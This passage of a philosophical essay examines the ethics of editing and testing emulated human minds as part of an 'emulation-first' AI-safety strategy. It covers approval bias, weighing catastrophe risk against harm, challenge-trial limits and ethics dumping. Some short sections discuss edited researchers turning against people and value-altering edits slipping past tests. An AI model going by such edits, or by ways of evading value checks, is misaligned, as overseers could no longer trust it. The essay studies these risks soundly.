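Howard uses the social theorist Jon Elster's idea of adaptive preferences to explain part of what is wrong with the clown's approval. People form these preferences when they unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can still get. The boy's injury ruled out many other lives he could have led, so his love of clowning may have been a response to its real value or a way of coping with the options he had left. Similarly, a variant whose edit can't be removed may sincerely like its new mind because it can't go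 back to its old one.

Approval can mislead even when the person has plenty of options. Howard discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's example of a hearing mother deciding whether to give her deaf baby, Stevie, cochlear implants. If she decides against them, he will probably grow up to value his place in the Deaf community and be glad of her choice, but he will probably also be glad if she decides in favour. Either prediction, taken alone, seems to justify the choice that would make it true. Howard concludes that we have to compare the attitudes that would follow from each option. But Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that, for some life-changing choices, asking whether people end up better off by their own judgment gives no unique answer, because they might be happy either way.

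The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative. Friedman (2015) quotes her two definitions in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it substantially changes your core preferences or how you experience being yourself. An edit could do both. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* that we can't assess dramatically new experiences in advance by imagining them, so the volunteer may not be able to tell whether she would like the edited life.

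*Effective altruism and transformative experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2019) asks whether someone facing a change in their preferences should consider only their current ones or also those they would acquire. If only current preferences count, the fact that a volunteer would learn to love a new life gives her no reason to try it. But acquired preferences can't settle whether an edit is justified, because the team could then justify almost any edit by choosing which preferences the variant acquires.

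Emulation would remove some of the guesswork. Nobody can meet Stevie both with and without implants, but the team can run an edited and an unedited copy for a year and question both. If each copy is glad of its own history, it may simply be attached to the life it has had. If the unedited copy gets to know the edited one and wishes it had received the edit too, while the edited copy doesn't want to change places, the team has much better evidence that the edit was good for the edited copy.

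### A mind built to welcome its own destruction

*Designing AI with Rights* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) describes Sun Probe, a conscious instrument that joyfully dives into the sun. Sun Probe approves of its treatment as completely as any mind could. Its first thought is to begin the three-day dive, which it regards as its own free choice.

Schwitzgebel and Garza find the case difficult, because a scientist might reasonably think a mission to the sun was worth dying for. If the probe were just as eager to die to test the temperature of a can of soda, its makers would clearly have given it too little respect for its own life. They suspect that the problem with the solar mission is how the probe came to want it. They compare the probe with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, becomes a solar scientist and eventually chooses the same mission. At launch, the two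 may differ only in their memories. But Second Probe has had years to consider other ways of living, so its choice is more fully its own. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that designers should give any AI with a humanlike ability to reflect on its values a real opportunity to explore and perhaps change them.

The team therefore can't tell from an approval alone how much weight to give it, since the two probes would say the same things. A copy of a volunteer starts out more like Second Probe, because the volunteer formed her values over a lifetime. If the team edited her copies to make them more willing, it would move them towards Sun Probe. Their approval would then show that the edit had worked, because the team designed the edit to produce approval, but it would be very weak evidence that the edit was good for them or that the team was entitled to make it.

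Making Emma as enthusiastic as Sun Probe could not excuse what OpenMind does to her, because her approval, like her consent, would come only after much of the shaping. Bradley and Saad point out that her approval also might not last, since she should be free to reflect on her values and might then change her mind. Keeping her approval by preventing that reflection would itself be wrong.

Bradley and Saad also argue that it would be wrong to create instances of Emma just to test whether her values are safe, even if being tested were one of their deepest desires. Many of the working-memory variants would have a similarly small purpose. A variant created only to help rule out the ninetieth of 136 candidate edits would be closer to the probe with the can of soda than to the one that studies the sun.

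In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) goes further and compares a class of delightedly servile AI persons to a race of slaves. He thinks self-respecting persons should be ready to reject other people's values and to rebel if oppressed enough.

### Forty approvals from a hundred variants

A team can also obtain unanimous approval without changing any variant's opinion of the edit, by deleting the variants that object. Suppose it makes 100 variants, of which 40 approve of the edit and 60 object, and then deletes the 60. The team can truthfully report that every surviving variant approves, although only 40 per cent of all the subjects did.

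The difference grows with each further edit. If the team gives the 40 survivors a second edit and deletes the 60 per cent who object, 16 are left. After a third edit with the same result, about six are left. Approval among the survivors is 100 per cent each time, although by the end the team has deleted about 94 of the original 100 variants for objecting.

Chwang's defence of later consent doesn't help this team. He considers the objection that lightning might kill someone before they can consent, and replies that we can judge an act either by what happens or by what the person acting could reasonably expect. By the first standard, the team has consent from 40 variants but not from the other 60. The second doesn't help the team if it knew the odds, because each copy was more likely to object than to approve.

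The team might not have known the odds at first. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses someone who is pulled back from an unsafe bridge and later condemns the rescue. On this view, his complaint doesn't make the rescue wrong if nobody could have known he would object, but it does make any further interference wrong. Similarly, the first few objections might not show that the team was wrong to try the edit, but they would give it a strong reason not to expect the next copy to approve. A team that makes all 100 variants at once can't learn from early objections before making the rest.

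Selection can also distort the choice of edits. Suppose that 10 of the 136 candidates improve memory, and 80 per cent of the variants that receive them approve. Another five do nothing for memory but make variants easy to please, so all their variants approve. If the team ranks the candidates by approval, the five useless edits come first. The team would then be unintentionally selecting for something like Sun Probe's contentment.

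### When approval would carry weight

The variant's approval would be much better evidence if an unedited copy, after learning how the variant's life had gone, agreed on reflection that the edit was worth having, because the edit can't have produced the copy's agreement. But the copy shares any hopes and blind spots the volunteer had, and if Paul is right, it may not be able to know what the edited life is like. Neither the copy nor the variant can waive the other's complaints.

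The team must also not have aimed for approval when it designed the edit or chose among the candidates. It could keep the approval scores sealed until it had chosen an edit on other grounds. That wouldn't rule out an edit that produces approval by accident, so the team should also ask the variant about things unrelated to the edit, such as a dull film that the volunteer disliked. If the variant loves the film, its approval of the edit is weaker evidence that the edit was good. But this check would miss an edit that distorted only the variant's opinion of itself.

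The count has to include every variant that objected and every variant that the team deleted, paused or found too confused to answer. If 40 of 100 variants approve, 50 object and 10 can't answer, the true share could be anywhere from 40 to 50 per cent, so the team shouldn't drop the 10 and report 44 per cent. Even a complete count doesn't establish how much approval is enough to make an edit permissible. If 95 variants approve, the other five may still have a complaint that the 95 can't withdraw for them.

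Finally, the team must offer to reverse the edit in the variant's running brain and to support the variant afterwards. This reduces the pressure to form adaptive preferences if the team makes a real offer from the start, before the variant gets used to having no alternative. Gerald Dworkin thought that rational people would want a kind of insurance against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, and a reliable means of reversal would provide some of it. But a variant that declines has shown only that it prefers its present state to a reversal. It might still wish the team had never edited it, but fear a second operation or losing what it has learned since the first.

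If a variant's approval met all four conditions, the team would have good evidence that the edit was good for that variant, and the variant could reasonably give up any claim to compensation. The team would still need memory tests to learn whether the edit had worked. But it would have had none of this evidence when it decided to go ahead. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy to have the money and still think the parent was wrong to bet it, and a variant could feel the same way about its better memory.

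## Whether averting an AI catastrophe could justify harming emulated subjects

A variant's approval comes too late to justify its edit, so anyone who defends harmful trials needs a reason that the team already has when it starts them. One possible reason is that the trials could help prevent an AI catastrophe. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
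2. Enhanced emulations would reduce that risk.
3. Developing them requires experiments that harm emulated subjects.
4. No less harmful method would reduce the risk as much.
5. It is permissible to impose harms of this size to avert losses of that size.
6. So the team may carry out the experiments.

### Would the experiments help?

Premise 1 can be true even if a catastrophe is unlikely, because a 5 per cent chance of losing eight billion people is serious. But the catastrophe must also come late enough for emulations to help prevent it, and they may be a long way off, since nobody has yet emulated even a worm.

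In support of Premise 2, Salamon noted that the United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. An emulation project with the same lead, running its researchers at a thousand times human speed, would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. Salamon thought emulation would probably improve our chances overall, but added that emulated researchers could design advanced AI faster than ordinary people. Enhancement would speed up both kinds of work, so it would reduce the risk only if it helped safety research more.

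Premise 3 is true of some harms but not others. If nobody can predict what an edit will do, testing it will sometimes hurt a variant. But the team doesn't have to delete its variants afterwards, or keep testing the ones that ask to stop. It might do those things to save money or time, but the argument doesn't justify them.

Premise 4 is doubtful because the team has other ways to get more out of emulations. Salamon mentioned trying variations in education as well as in biology. A team could teach copies of a talented volunteer in different ways, then make more copies of the one that learned best. A bad course would probably harm a copy less than a bad edit would. The team could also run more unedited copies, or run them faster, and governments could slow AI development. A defender of the argument has to show how much enhancement would add to these measures, and it may add much less than it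 would achieve on its own.

### Putting numbers on the trade-off

A simple estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk is

R × s × c − h,

where R is the chance of an AI catastrophe without the programme, s is the chance that the programme produces enhanced emulations in time, and c is the chance that they then avert a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The last term, h, is the chance that the programme causes a catastrophe itself, perhaps because its brain research speeds up unsafe AI or because an edited researcher turns against people.

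Nobody knows these numbers. The table shows three sets of guesses and assumes that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people.

| | Hopeful | Middle | Doubtful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catastrophe (R) | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Programme succeeds in time (s) | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Success averts the catastrophe (c) | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Programme causes a catastrophe (h) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
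| Net reduction in risk | 0.39% | 0.01% | −0.0075% |
| Expected lives saved | 31 million | 800,000 | −600,000 |

None of these guesses is absurd, but the programme's expected effect ranges from 31 million lives saved to 600,000 lost, depending on which set is used. In the middle estimate, the expected benefit of enhancement falls to zero if unedited emulations would have averted half of the same catastrophes anyway.

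These benefits have to be weighed against the harms to the variants. The full safety test on copies of 300 people takes 900,000 runs, so if the edit seriously harms 1 variant in 1,000, it harms 900 of them. On the middle guesses, the test saves an expected 800,000 lives, or almost 900 for each variant harmed. But if the team deletes every variant at the end of its run, and each deletion is as bad as a death, the test does as much harm as 900,000 deaths, which outweighs the lives saved. The team can change this result by storing the variants with a credible plan to restart them.

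Someone who counts future generations might multiply the 800,000 by a million, but would then have to multiply the 600,000 lives lost under the doubtful guesses by the same factor. Higher stakes therefore make it more important to find out whether the programme would help, but not more likely that it would.

### Consequentialists and absolutists

Even if the programme would save more lives than it took, Premise 5 might be false. Consequentialists judge an act only by its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* illustrates the difficulty with the example of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. If nothing else were at stake, a consequentialist would have to tell the surgeon to do it. A consequentialist would probably say that the team must run its trials given the hopeful guesses, but must not run them given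 the doubtful ones.

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. Absolutists among them allow no exceptions. Kant, for example, endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish".

An absolutist still has to decide which of the team's acts to forbid. Many rely on the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Catholic theology. It forbids people to intend serious harm, either as an end or as a means to something good, but sometimes allows them to cause harm they only foresee. If an edit gives a variant seizures, the team didn't intend them and would have preferred to avoid them. But if the team fakes a death in the family to see how a variant copes, it intends the variant's grief, because the test depends on it. An absolutist could therefore accept some risky trials on willing copies, yet forbid the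 bereavement test even if it would save the world.

Many people find that last verdict fanatical, and would say the same of someone who refused to torture one innocent person to stop a hidden nuclear bomb from killing a million.

### The threshold and the charge that it is arbitrary

*Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), by the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, describes Michael Moore's threshold deontology. Moore holds that we may not kill or torture one innocent person to save two or three others, but that doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps required, if it would save enough people.

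The threshold can be the same for every wrong or rise with the seriousness of the wrong. If it rises, the team would need a much better reason to terrify a variant for a month than to bore it for an afternoon. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that if people have rights of this kind, animals have weaker ones. The threshold for harming an emulated mouse would then be lower than for harming an emulated person, but still above zero.

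Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If a thousand lives are enough to justify torture, why aren't 900? A fixed threshold also has strange results. If the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger, someone could make torture permissible by endangering one more. Emulation would make this easy. If 999 emulations were about to be lost in a server fire, a team could start another copy on the same server.

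In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore replies that whether thresholds are arbitrary depends on how deontological duties work. If a duty is a very weighty reason, it makes sense that something even weightier can override it. The exact threshold may be vague, but some cases can still clearly pass it, just as some men are clearly bald even though there is no exact point at which a man becomes bald.

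This reply works well for clear cases, but the trials are not a clear case. Suppose we count each serious harm the team causes as heavily as 1,000 deaths it fails to prevent. The 900 harmed variants then count as 900,000 deaths, more than the 800,000 lives saved on the middle guesses. With a weight of 500, the trials would go ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a threshold that rises with the seriousness of the wrong may be equivalent to this kind of weighted consequentialism. If so, threshold deontology hasn't really avoided adding up harms and benefits.

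The torture example also assumes that torture will work. The team running the trials will almost certainly harm someone, but under the middle guesses it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 10,000. A threshold deontologist has to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving eight billion people counts the same as saving 800,000 people for certain. Philosophers have only recently begun to work out how deontologists should handle uncertain outcomes. Someone who thinks we may torture a terrorist's innocent child to stop a bomb could consistently refuse to do it for a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping one.

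### Volunteers who agreed to catch COVID-19

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (2020) proposed doing this with COVID-19. Researchers would recruit only healthy people in low-risk age groups who were likely to catch the virus anyway, and would monitor them closely.

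British researchers began such a trial in March 2021. According to *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection*, they gave the virus to 34 adults aged 18 to 30. Eighteen developed a lasting infection, and none became seriously unwell. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* describes follow-up visits over the next year.

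Even if none of 34 people falls seriously ill, the risk of serious illness could still be as high as 8 per cent. The researchers had better evidence, because by 2021 doctors had seen how the virus affected huge numbers of young adults. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the charity 1Day Sooner that a healthy volunteer had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. It also cites a review of 276 challenge trials with more than 15,000 participants, which found 24 serious adverse events and no deaths or permanent injuries.

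The working-memory team can't cite this record as a precedent for its early trials. Unlike infections, edits don't occur naturally, so the team would have no outside evidence of how dangerous one is. The first copy to try an edit has about a 9 per cent chance of being disabled, which is 900 times the estimated risk of death for a COVID-19 volunteer.

### Limits on the risk that volunteers may take

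Ethicists disagree about whether there should be a limit on the risk to healthy volunteers. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* lists several reasons for a limit: researchers have special duties to their subjects, everyone's basic interests matter equally, and the public might stop trusting research. David Resnik proposes limiting the chance of death, permanent disability or other serious harm to about 1 per cent, but would let researchers go slightly higher for a compelling public health problem. Others suggest setting the limit at the risk of death that living organ donors accept, which Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues put at 0.03 to 0.5 per cent.

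The later safety test, which aims to show a harm rate below 1 in 1,000, fits under Resnik's limit, but the first trial of each edit exceeds it. If harmful edits disable half the copies that receive them, the team would have to reduce the share of harmful edits from 18 per cent to 2 per cent before trying any on a person. That would take much better screening than the mouse trials provide.

Other ethicists reject a fixed limit and ask only whether the benefits are great enough. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues describe a scheme by Williams and colleagues in which the required benefit rises steeply with the risk. Once the risk to each participant is above 1 per cent, the expected benefit to the population must be at least

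1,000 × x²

times the expected harm to participants, where x is the risk as a percentage. A study with a 10 per cent risk of death would need a ratio of 100,000 to 1.

If we treat disablement like death, a 9 per cent risk requires a ratio of 81,000 harms prevented to each one caused. The first trials of the 136 edits would disable about 12 copies, so they would have to prevent almost a million comparable harms. The programme meets this standard on the hopeful guesses and narrowly misses it on the middle ones, before we count any harm from later trials. Williams and colleagues offer their figures as a starting point for discussion, so a narrow miss isn't decisive. But opponents of a fixed limit have a further reason to be careful, because, as Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues point out, a very dangerous study would need strong evidence of its benefits, which researchers can rarely provide in advance.

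The people running the trials may also be too willing to accept risk. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues report a survey in which experts on challenge trials were more willing than the British public to let volunteers take part, at every level of risk. A team that fears advanced AI might be even more willing to accept risk than those experts.

### Wartime experiments and the plague city

Defendants at the Nuremberg Doctors' Trial also argued that necessity justified what they had done. In a defence argument published by Harvard Law School, a lawyer said that epidemics have to be fought and that scientists in other nations had also experimented on people.

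Another lawyer, Robert Servatius, made the case in its simplest form while questioning Andrew Ivy, the physician who advised the prosecution. In the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Extract from the Testimony of Prosecution Expert Witness Dr. Andrew C. Ivy*, Servatius asks Ivy to imagine a city with the plague. Ivy has a drug that might stop it but must first test it on somebody, and the mayor offers him a criminal condemned to death. Ivy says he would refuse. He argues that if doctors killed people whenever it seemed useful, the public would lose faith in medicine, and medicine would no longer be able to do good.

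Ivy's reason is about consequences, so it is weaker when the alternative is the end of humanity, since no public would remain to lose faith. But the emulation-first strategy also depends on trust, because it relies on emulated researchers to stay loyal to humans while they build safe AI. Those researchers would know what the team had done to copies of them.

Gerhard Rose, an expert on tropical diseases, defended typhus vaccine experiments on prisoners at Buchenwald, although he had protested against them at the time. In *Extracts from the Testimony of Defendant Rose*, he says the experiments produced four main results, including that a trusted vaccine did not give the protection doctors expected. He told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, which convicted him, that the victims "did not die in vain" and presented the sacrifice of human lives as one of only two options.

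Even if the experiments saved soldiers and civilians from a useless vaccine, they were still atrocities. The prisoners had not agreed to them, and doctors could have compared vaccines more slowly among people exposed to typhus naturally. The working-memory team would start with volunteers, which is a very important difference, but that difference disappears once the team continues a trial on a copy that has refused.

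### Refusing also has victims

Bradley and Saad consider the same defence in the case of OpenMind. The company might say that treating Emma well would let less ethical rivals win, leave humanity exposed to unsafe emulations, or delay enormous benefits to civilisation. They reply that history is full of atrocities in which people harmed outsiders for the good of their own group, and that in other areas of life we set a very high bar for harming some people to possibly benefit others. They conclude that we should be sceptical by default, but they don't claim that such harm could never be justified.

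Their reply shows why we should distrust people who say that harm is necessary, but those people are not always wrong. If the team refuses to run its trials, billions of people could die in an AI catastrophe that enhanced emulations would have prevented. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* raises a general objection to some deontological distinctions, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it. A person about to die has little reason to care whether someone kills her or fails to save her. The victims of an AI catastrophe would likewise take no comfort in the team's refusal to harm emulated subjects.

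A reader of the essay suggested that people might still treat doing harm as worse than allowing it because it may be easy to create a crisis and then "solve" it by sacrificing other people. This concern applies to any company that builds dangerous AI and then wants to experiment on emulations to protect us from it, but not to a team that had no part in creating the danger. In either case, it doesn't address the harm to the victims.

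On the middle guesses, if the team refuses to run the trials, each person on Earth faces an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. All eight billion have a real complaint, but each would bear far less than the first copy's 9 per cent risk, and none would be asked to endure a month of terror. Which side has the stronger claim depends on whether complaints are added together, which favours the eight billion, or compared one at a time, which favours the copy.

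### What consent could license

Consent can avoid much of this conflict, because to help others, a person may accept risks that nobody may force on her. *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* describes a simple libertarian view on which consent by a competent adult justifies any research risk, and notes that this view has little support. Under international research guidelines, some risks are unacceptable even when the research is valuable and the adult is willing. But on most views, a well-informed copy could agree to dull tests, headaches and a small risk of serious injury, and a great enough benefit might justify asking it to accept somewhat more.

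Consent can't cover trials on copies that refuse, variants too confused to decide, copies the team has to deceive, or emulated mice. For these trials, the team would have to rely on Premise 5 without help from consent. Premise 4 is also harder to defend, because the team doesn't need unwilling copies if willing ones are available. If no copy will agree after a fair explanation, that is some evidence that the trial is too burdensome.

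A defender who still wanted to impose harm without consent would have to show that the programme lowers the risk of catastrophe overall, counting the danger it adds. It would have to lower the risk more than the best alternative, such as having unedited emulations work for longer, even on reasonably pessimistic assumptions. The defender would also have to justify each experiment separately.

Even then, the team would still have a duty to avoid unnecessary suffering and care for damaged variants. People outside the team should check the estimates and be able to end the programme, and some of these people should be emulations who could have been chosen as subjects.

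## How ethical limits would slow or distort the plan, and what unrestrained rivals change

Protecting emulated subjects takes time, and the emulation-first strategy is largely a plan for gaining time. In Salamon and Shulman's example, emulations running a thousand times faster than humans do 4,000 years of safety work during a four-year lead over rivals. Salamon also imagined repeatedly testing an emulated person from the same starting point, then placing copies in carefully designed roles, a little like prisoners in the Panopticon, a prison whose guards can watch every cell. The group might be more predictable than any of its members, but Salamon accepted that moral objections might prevent this approach.

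Even then, Salamon expected some advantages to remain. Emulated people might live indefinitely, so they might think more about the long term. They would also speed up whenever computers did, so the AI programs they studied would not seem to them to be getting faster. Ethical limits would therefore remove only part of the strategy's value. How much they remove depends on how long they delay the work and how they change its results.

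### How much time careful testing takes

At a thousand times human speed, each of the 3,000 five-year runs in the full safety test takes 1.8 days. A team with enough computers could do all the runs at once and finish in under two days. Doing them one after another would take 15 years, almost four times the team's lead.

Between these extremes, the time depends on the number of groups:

calendar time = number of groups × length of a run ÷ speed.

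Suppose the team stops after any group in which a copy suffers serious harm. The table shows how long a test with no serious harm takes under four schedules, and how many copies the team should expect to harm if the edit harms 1 in 100.

| Schedule | Time for 3,000 clean runs | Copies harmed by a 1-in-100 edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All together | 1.8 days | 30 |
| 100 at a time | 55 days | 1.6 |
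| Groups that double in size | 22 days | 1.4 |
| One at a time | 15 years | 1 |

Starting with one copy and doubling the group size each round takes 12 rounds. This spares more than 28 copies and adds 20 days, about 1.4 per cent of a four-year lead. Running the copies one at a time would spare, on average, less than half a copy more, but would take several times as long as the entire lead.

Human reviewers could easily take longer than the tests. If a committee spends two weeks on the results of each round, the reviews add 168 days. A committee of emulated people running at the same speed as the variants would finish two weeks of deliberation in 20 minutes, but nobody outside could follow its work. The team could let emulated reviewers approve most rounds and wait for human reviewers only before the first and last rounds. The test would then take about 50 days.

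Delaying an enhancement also sets the team back less than delaying everything else would, because unedited researchers can keep working while the team tests the edit. Suppose the edit makes a researcher 20 per cent more productive. If the team used it from the first day, each researcher would do the equivalent of 4,800 years of ordinary work during the lead. If the team spent six months testing it first, each would do 4,700.

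Larger tests would use a lot of computing power that could otherwise go to safety research. Testing the edit separately on copies of 300 people takes 4.5 million subject-years. A project that can run 3,000 copies at a time would need all its machines for a year and a half, or three-eighths of its lead, so it would have a good reason to edit fewer people.

All these figures depend on the thousandfold speed. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) takes it from Hanson's estimate of how fast emulations might generally think. Present simulations are much slower. Bradley and Saad mention a supercomputer model of a human-scale cerebellum, with about 68 billion simple neurons, that ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled. At that speed, a five-year run would take 3,000 years. At ordinary human speed it would take five years, so a team with a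 four-year lead would lose it before finishing the first full run, however many copies it ran in parallel.

### When slower testing makes the result safer

Waiting makes an edit safer only if the team learns something in the meantime that could change what it does next. The team can learn from testing small groups first and from running the tests for longer. At a thousandfold speed, a harm that first appears after thirty subjective years would show up in 11 days. The team learns nothing while a file sits in a committee's queue for three months, so that delay doesn't make the edit safer.

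Pauses between edits can also help. Eth notes that each modification carries a risk of value drift, and expects emulations to avoid changes that would turn them into people they don't want to be. An edited researcher could spend a subjective year, less than nine hours of real time, examining how the first edit had affected her before she accepted a second.

Delaying the first emulation is less clearly safe. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If ethical disputes held it back for twenty years, the first emulations might arrive on computers that could run vast numbers of them at high speed. Salamon's example requires such hardware. Whether that hardware is a danger or an advantage depends on who develops emulation first and how carefully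 they use the time.

Stopping an emulation programme halfway could be worse than finishing it or never starting. Eth agrees with Bostrom that the most dangerous route to advanced AI is neuromorphic AI, which borrows some features of the brain without copying any particular person. Such a system would be as messy as a brain, which would make it hard to align, but it would lack a person's compassion. A programme that mapped brains and modelled neurons for decades, then abandoned its human trials on ethical grounds, would leave behind much of the knowledge that builders of neuromorphic AI need. Before governments fund the research that leads up to human trials, they should therefore decide which trials they could accept.

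### Which edits and subjects the rules favour

Ethical rules also affect which edits a team keeps. Suppose a team tests each edit on 100 copies and abandons it at the first harm it detects. One edit gives 5 per cent of copies an obvious headache. Another makes 5 per cent of copies indifferent to other people, but the tests detect this in only one in ten affected copies. The headache edit has a 0.6 per cent chance of passing, while the indifference edit has a 61 per cent chance. A team that followed the rule in good faith would probably keep the indifference edit, which is far more dangerous in someone whose job is to make AI safe.

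The team can reduce this distortion by tolerating more of the minor harms that copies have agreed to risk, such as headaches, and by putting more effort into testing values. The extra testing might involve more of the deceptive tests that break the rules on consent. A team that refuses to deceive its subjects will know less about their loyalties, so it should trust its edited researchers with less power.

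The right to withdraw gives the team a motive to choose volunteers whose copies seldom use it. Eth expects the first emulated people to be more ethical than average, because the public would debate whom to scan and more people would favor someone better than themselves than someone worse. But if emulations later compete for work, Eth thinks market forces would select much more strongly for profitable workers. Trials could also favor people who don't complain. Researchers copied from such people would cause few delays, but they might also raise few objections when a manager wanted to release an unsafe AI.

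If the rules protect human copies better than emulated mice, the team will do more of its work on mice. A two-year mouse life takes under 18 hours at a thousandfold speed, so the team could collect a lot of mouse data while it waited for permission to run one emulated person. But tests on mice can't show whether an edit weakens honesty. The team might also begin to prefer edits it can test on mice, such as ones that speed up maze learning, over edits that would help someone think about AI.

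Some teams would give up enhancement altogether. If the work divides easily among copies, they would lose little, because running unedited people on 20 per cent more computers would achieve as much as an edit that makes each person 20 per cent more productive. They would lose much more if AI safety includes problems that no number of ordinary researchers can solve.

### Whether emulation can still come first

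According to the McGovern Institute, hundreds of scientists and a worldwide community of proofreaders, using several AI tools, took six years to map a fly's brain. The institute cites 10 to 15 years for a mouse, which would put the wiring map alone at 2036 at the earliest.

Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their main evidence was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. The report estimated that Anthropic was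 progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up.

These forecasts change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous estimate. In the group's August model, even the most aggressive forecaster gave less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group inferred in November. The forecasters could be wrong again, but even if superhuman AI researchers arrived five years later than they expect, that would still be several years before the earliest estimate for the mouse map.

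AI could speed up brain mapping too. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at the McGovern Institute, builds AI agents that help construct wiring diagrams. The mouse map would take 6 to 9 years instead of 10 to 15 if the 1.7-fold speed-up applied to it. To finish it by the end of 2027, researchers would have to work at least nine times as fast as the estimates assume, and even then they would have mapped only a mouse brain.

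Some of the work also depends on living brains. Eth argues that emulation will probably require nanoscale probes that record activity inside the synapses of living animals. AI might help to design the probes, but people still have to build them, implant them in animals and wait for the animals to act. Researchers also don't agree about how much detail emulation requires, so they don't know when they could stop collecting it.

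If Lifland and colleagues are roughly right, a few weeks of extra safety testing make no difference to whether emulation comes first, because the team will have no emulated people to test. The delay could still matter if AI development were paused. Governments might halt it for decades, as they do in the story of Emma, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A long, stable pause would give emulation time to catch up, but it would also leave plenty of time for careful trials, so a few weeks would matter only if the pause were about to collapse.

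Delay would matter more if a partly controlled AI produced the emulations, as Salamon suggested. Several companies with similar AI systems might then reach emulation within weeks of one another, and the leader could lose its place by running a 50-day test. But an AI able to reconstruct a human mind could probably do much of the safety research itself. People would then want the emulations mainly as trustworthy overseers, and experimental edits that might change the emulations' values would make them worse at that job.

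### Monkeys with a human gene

If one country forbids an experiment, researchers may move it to a place or organization with weaker rules, a practice called ethics dumping. *Ethics Dumping Case Studies from North-South Research Collaborations* (Schroeder, Cook Lucas and colleagues, 2018) collects cases made possible largely by loopholes in the ethics governance of low- and middle-income countries.

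One experiment on enhancing an animal's mind shows how hard it can be to decide whether this has happened. *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers in Kunming, China, used a virus to insert the human version of the gene MCPH1 into monkey embryos and produced 11 altered monkeys. They wanted to know how the gene contributed to the evolution of the human brain. People with badly damaged copies have very small brains.

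Five of the 11 survived. One pair of twins was miscarried at 136 days, and another monkey died 76 days after birth for reasons the researchers could not identify. They killed three second-generation fetuses to study their brain tissue, and ordinary monkeys and fetuses for comparison.

The surviving monkeys' brains were no larger than usual, but they matured more slowly, as human brains do. On average, the volume of grey matter in their cortex peaked 164 days later than in ordinary monkeys. In a memory test, the monkeys saw a coloured shape on a screen and had to pick it out again after a delay of up to 32 seconds. The altered monkeys were more accurate and reacted faster than ordinary ones. Shi and colleagues called the memory result preliminary. With so few animals, one exceptional monkey could have made a large difference.

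Committees in Kunming had approved the experiment. Shi and colleagues argued that rhesus monkeys raised fewer ethical concerns than apes because their ancestors separated from ours about 25 million years ago. One critic, quoted in Inquirer's *Chinese scientists create monkeys with human brain genes*, objected that "to humanize them is to cause harm", since such an animal would have no place to lead a meaningful life. Larry Baum of Hong Kong University replied that the researchers had changed a few DNA letters in one of about 20,000 genes, while humans and rhesus monkeys differ in millions of letters.

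The paper had an American co-author, Martin Styner of the University of North Carolina. In MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists have put human brain genes in monkeys*, he said he had only trained Chinese students to extract brain volumes from scans and had considered taking his name off the paper. He also said that researchers could not have done parts of the study in the United States, and that attempts to find a Western publisher had failed.

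On this evidence, the case is not a clear example of ethics dumping. Chinese scientists designed and ran the experiment in their own institutes, and Styner's account doesn't suggest that he sent it there to escape American rules. But it shows that a researcher can contribute expertise to work he could not do at home. The research also continued despite the objections. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes monkeys with another human gene, SRGAP2C, made by a group that included several of the same scientists.

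An emulation team could move its work much more easily than a monkey lab, which needs keepers, vets and buildings. The team could send a volunteer's file to a foreign server in an afternoon, or stay at home and hand the file to a contractor or a military project with weaker rules. A ban would work better if it applied to anyone who ordered or paid for the trial, wherever it ran, because a ban based only on the computers' location would accomplish very little.

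### Racing against someone worse

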